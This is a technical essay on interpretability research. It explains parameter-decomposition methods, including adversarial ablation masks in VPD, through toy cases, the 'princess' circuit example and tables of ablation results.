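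In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) used a counterexample of this kind to justify a stricter definition. Components are inactive on an input only if one can remove them fully or partly, in any combination, without changing the output. Under this definition, b and c are not inactive. They could not check every combination, so their method estimated each component's importance from gradients and kept a fixed number with the highest scores. They acknowledge that saturated attention could make these estimates inaccurate. They tested the method only on toy networks, and each component took as much memory as the whole network.

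Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the gradient estimates with real ablations. Their method splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. A rank-one piece responds to one direction in its input and writes one direction to its output. A separate trained function gives each piece an importance value g between 0 and 1 for every input. The method then multiplies the piece by a mask:

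mask = g + (1 − g) × r

Here r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always has a mask of 1, so it stays intact. With an importance of 0.4, the mask can be anything from 0.4 to 1, and with an importance of 0, anything from 0 to 1. Training makes the masked network match the original while keeping the importance values as low as possible.

If both parts in case A have an importance of 0, their masks vary independently. Masks of 0.9 for u and 0.2 for v give 10 + 2.7 − 0.6 = 12.1 instead of 10. Training can prevent such errors only by raising both importance values.

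However, random masks rarely produce the worst combination. Suppose 100 parts each add 1 and another 100 each subtract 1, and all have an importance of 0. When a random mask removes some of them, their effects largely cancel, so the output typically changes by about 4. Removing only the 100 negative parts changes it by 100, but random sampling would almost never find that combination.

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added an adversary in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), and named the method VPD, for adversarial parameter decomposition. The adversary is an optimiser that adjusts r by gradient ascent to make the masked output diverge further from the original. It can change the masks only as far as the importance values allow. Training uses both random and adversarial masks. When they trained without the adversary, they found masks that made the network's predictions worse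 than random.

The stricter test also lets researchers combine explanations. In the single-weight example, a would pass the joint-removal test as the explanation for one input, and b would pass for another. Keeping both would give a weight of 10, which is wrong for both inputs. An explanation that passes the stricter test holds whichever of the other components are present, so it still holds when components from another explanation are added.

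### The princess example

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, about 10,000 of which ended up in use. On average, 205 pieces had an importance above zero at each token.

To explain a single prediction, they pruned these pieces further. After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They looked for the pieces behind this prediction with and without adversarial masks, and then tested each set in several ways:

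| Pieces kept | Others ablated as far as allowed | Others ablated at random | Others ablated adversarially |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, found without random or adversarial masks | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150, found with both | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The table gives the probability of "her". The six pieces are easy to interpret. Four carry the information that a princess is female from the word "princess" to the word "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and promote a pronoun. The six pieces also produce "her" after "The lady lost". A researcher using the usual tests would probably accept them as the whole explanation, but the adversary can almost eliminate the prediction while leaving all six intact.

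The two pathways are real, since removing just one of the six pieces from the full model changed its top prediction to "his". The researchers argue that the small circuit leaves out the suppression of other pathways that would predict different words. Removing everything else removes those pathways too, so nothing has to suppress them. This resembles case A, and it would also explain why the six pieces give "her" a higher probability than the full model does.

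A search that used random masks without an adversary kept 14 pieces, and adversarial ablation again lowered the probability of "her" below 0.0005. Even the set of 150 pieces is incomplete, since adversarial ablation lowers the probability to 0.443.

The full model's response to a removal can also differ completely from a pruned circuit's. After "< u , v", the full model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues used adversarial masks to find a set of 158 pieces for this prediction. They then removed the pieces through which layer 1's attention writes its output at the last token:

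| Network | Probability of ">" after the removal |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.015 |
| The set, others ablated as far as allowed | about 1.000 |
| The set, others ablated adversarially | 0.021 |

The removed pieces are essential in the full model but seem useless once the other pieces are removed too. A researcher who ablated parts inside the pruned circuit to check its explanation would therefore wrongly find that they have no effect.

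### What the test keeps in the small cases

The next table compares the smallest sets that pass each test. Later parts recompute after every ablation.

| Case | Others removed together | Others ablated in any combination |
|---|---|---|
| A, cancelling pair | neither part | u and v |
| B, cancelling paths | neither part | w |
| C, redundant pair | u or v | u or v |
| D, standby part | u or v | u or v |

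The adversary makes a difference in cases A and B. In case A, leaving either part unprotected lets the adversary change the output by 3. In case B, the adversary can raise the output from 10 to 13 by removing w and leaving u in place, so the set must include w. Once w is protected, u can have any value, because w subtracts whatever u adds. The test therefore finds w but not u, even though u directly adds 3 to the output. A researcher would see that w subtracts something and would have to use path patching or the weights to find out what.

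In case C, either part is enough to reach the limit of 3, so the adversary can do no damage once one of them is safe. As a compromise, u and v can each have an importance of 0.5, and together they never fall below 3. Whether training leads to this compromise depends on the penalty, which is the sum of the importance values after each is raised to a power p. In the princess example, p was 0.3, which makes the penalty 1.62 for two values of 0.5 and only 1 for a single value of 1, so the search would keep one part and drop its duplicate.

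In case D, the search may keep the standby part v and discard u, because the adversarial test does not favour u over v. A search that removes parts one after another can do the same.

If the adversary is strong enough, an adversarial test guarantees that the discarded parts cannot change the output, separately or jointly, as long as the kept parts remain. It does not establish whether the discarded parts contribute, because redundant and compensated parts can be active and still meet this condition.

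### How strong the adversary should be

The published decomposition does not fully meet its own standard. Bushnaq and colleagues attacked it with increasing numbers of gradient steps and measured how far the predictions moved from those of the original model:

| Steps of attack | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

The model has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, so giving every token the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. With 160 steps, the adversary makes the predictions far worse than that by ablating only parts rated unimportant in the decomposition. The adversary used the same masks for all 128 texts in the test, so the damage is less likely to have come from peculiarities of a single text. The researchers expect that better training could make the decomposition substantially more robust.

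The pieces rated unimportant also matter somewhat without an attack. With all pieces present, the decomposed model has a loss of 2.72, close to the original's 2.71. Keeping only the pieces with an importance above zero raises the loss to 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12% of its training compute. The model is also very small, with 67 million parameters, and the method has not yet been shown to work on larger ones.

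Complete robustness would be the wrong goal, however, because a network can hold more circuits than it has neurons, and circuits unused on a given input still add a little noise to the output. If the 200 parts above were such noise, with 100 contributing +1 and 100 contributing −1, their contributions would sum to zero on the ordinary run, but an adversary could change the output by 100 by removing every negative part. The test would then count all 200 parts as important, although none of them does anything useful on that input.

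To prevent this, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same r values for every text in a batch, because noise that is negative on one text is often positive on another. If the signs on a second text are unrelated to those on the first, removing the same 100 parts will typically change its output by about 10 instead of 100. The adversary can still exploit a cancelling pair that works the same way on many texts. The princess example uses a single prompt, so the adversary can fit its masks to that prompt's noise, which may be why some of the 150 pieces are there.

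Splitting weights into rank-one pieces can also make the test too strict. Suppose a mechanism consists of two pieces and the network doesn't need it on some input. Removing the whole mechanism is harmless, but the adversary may remove only one piece and leave the other to disturb the output. The method would then count both pieces as important. Treating them as one component would avoid this, but VPD groups pieces into components only after training.

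Researchers have not agreed on how robust an explanation must be to count as faithful. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a decomposition is robust enough if it withstands the ablations researchers are likely to perform. Someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology, for example, would remove one set of pieces for all inputs and would need the model to behave normally on other subjects. This use requires protection against combinations whose removal does damage across many texts, but not against those whose removal causes a failure on only one.
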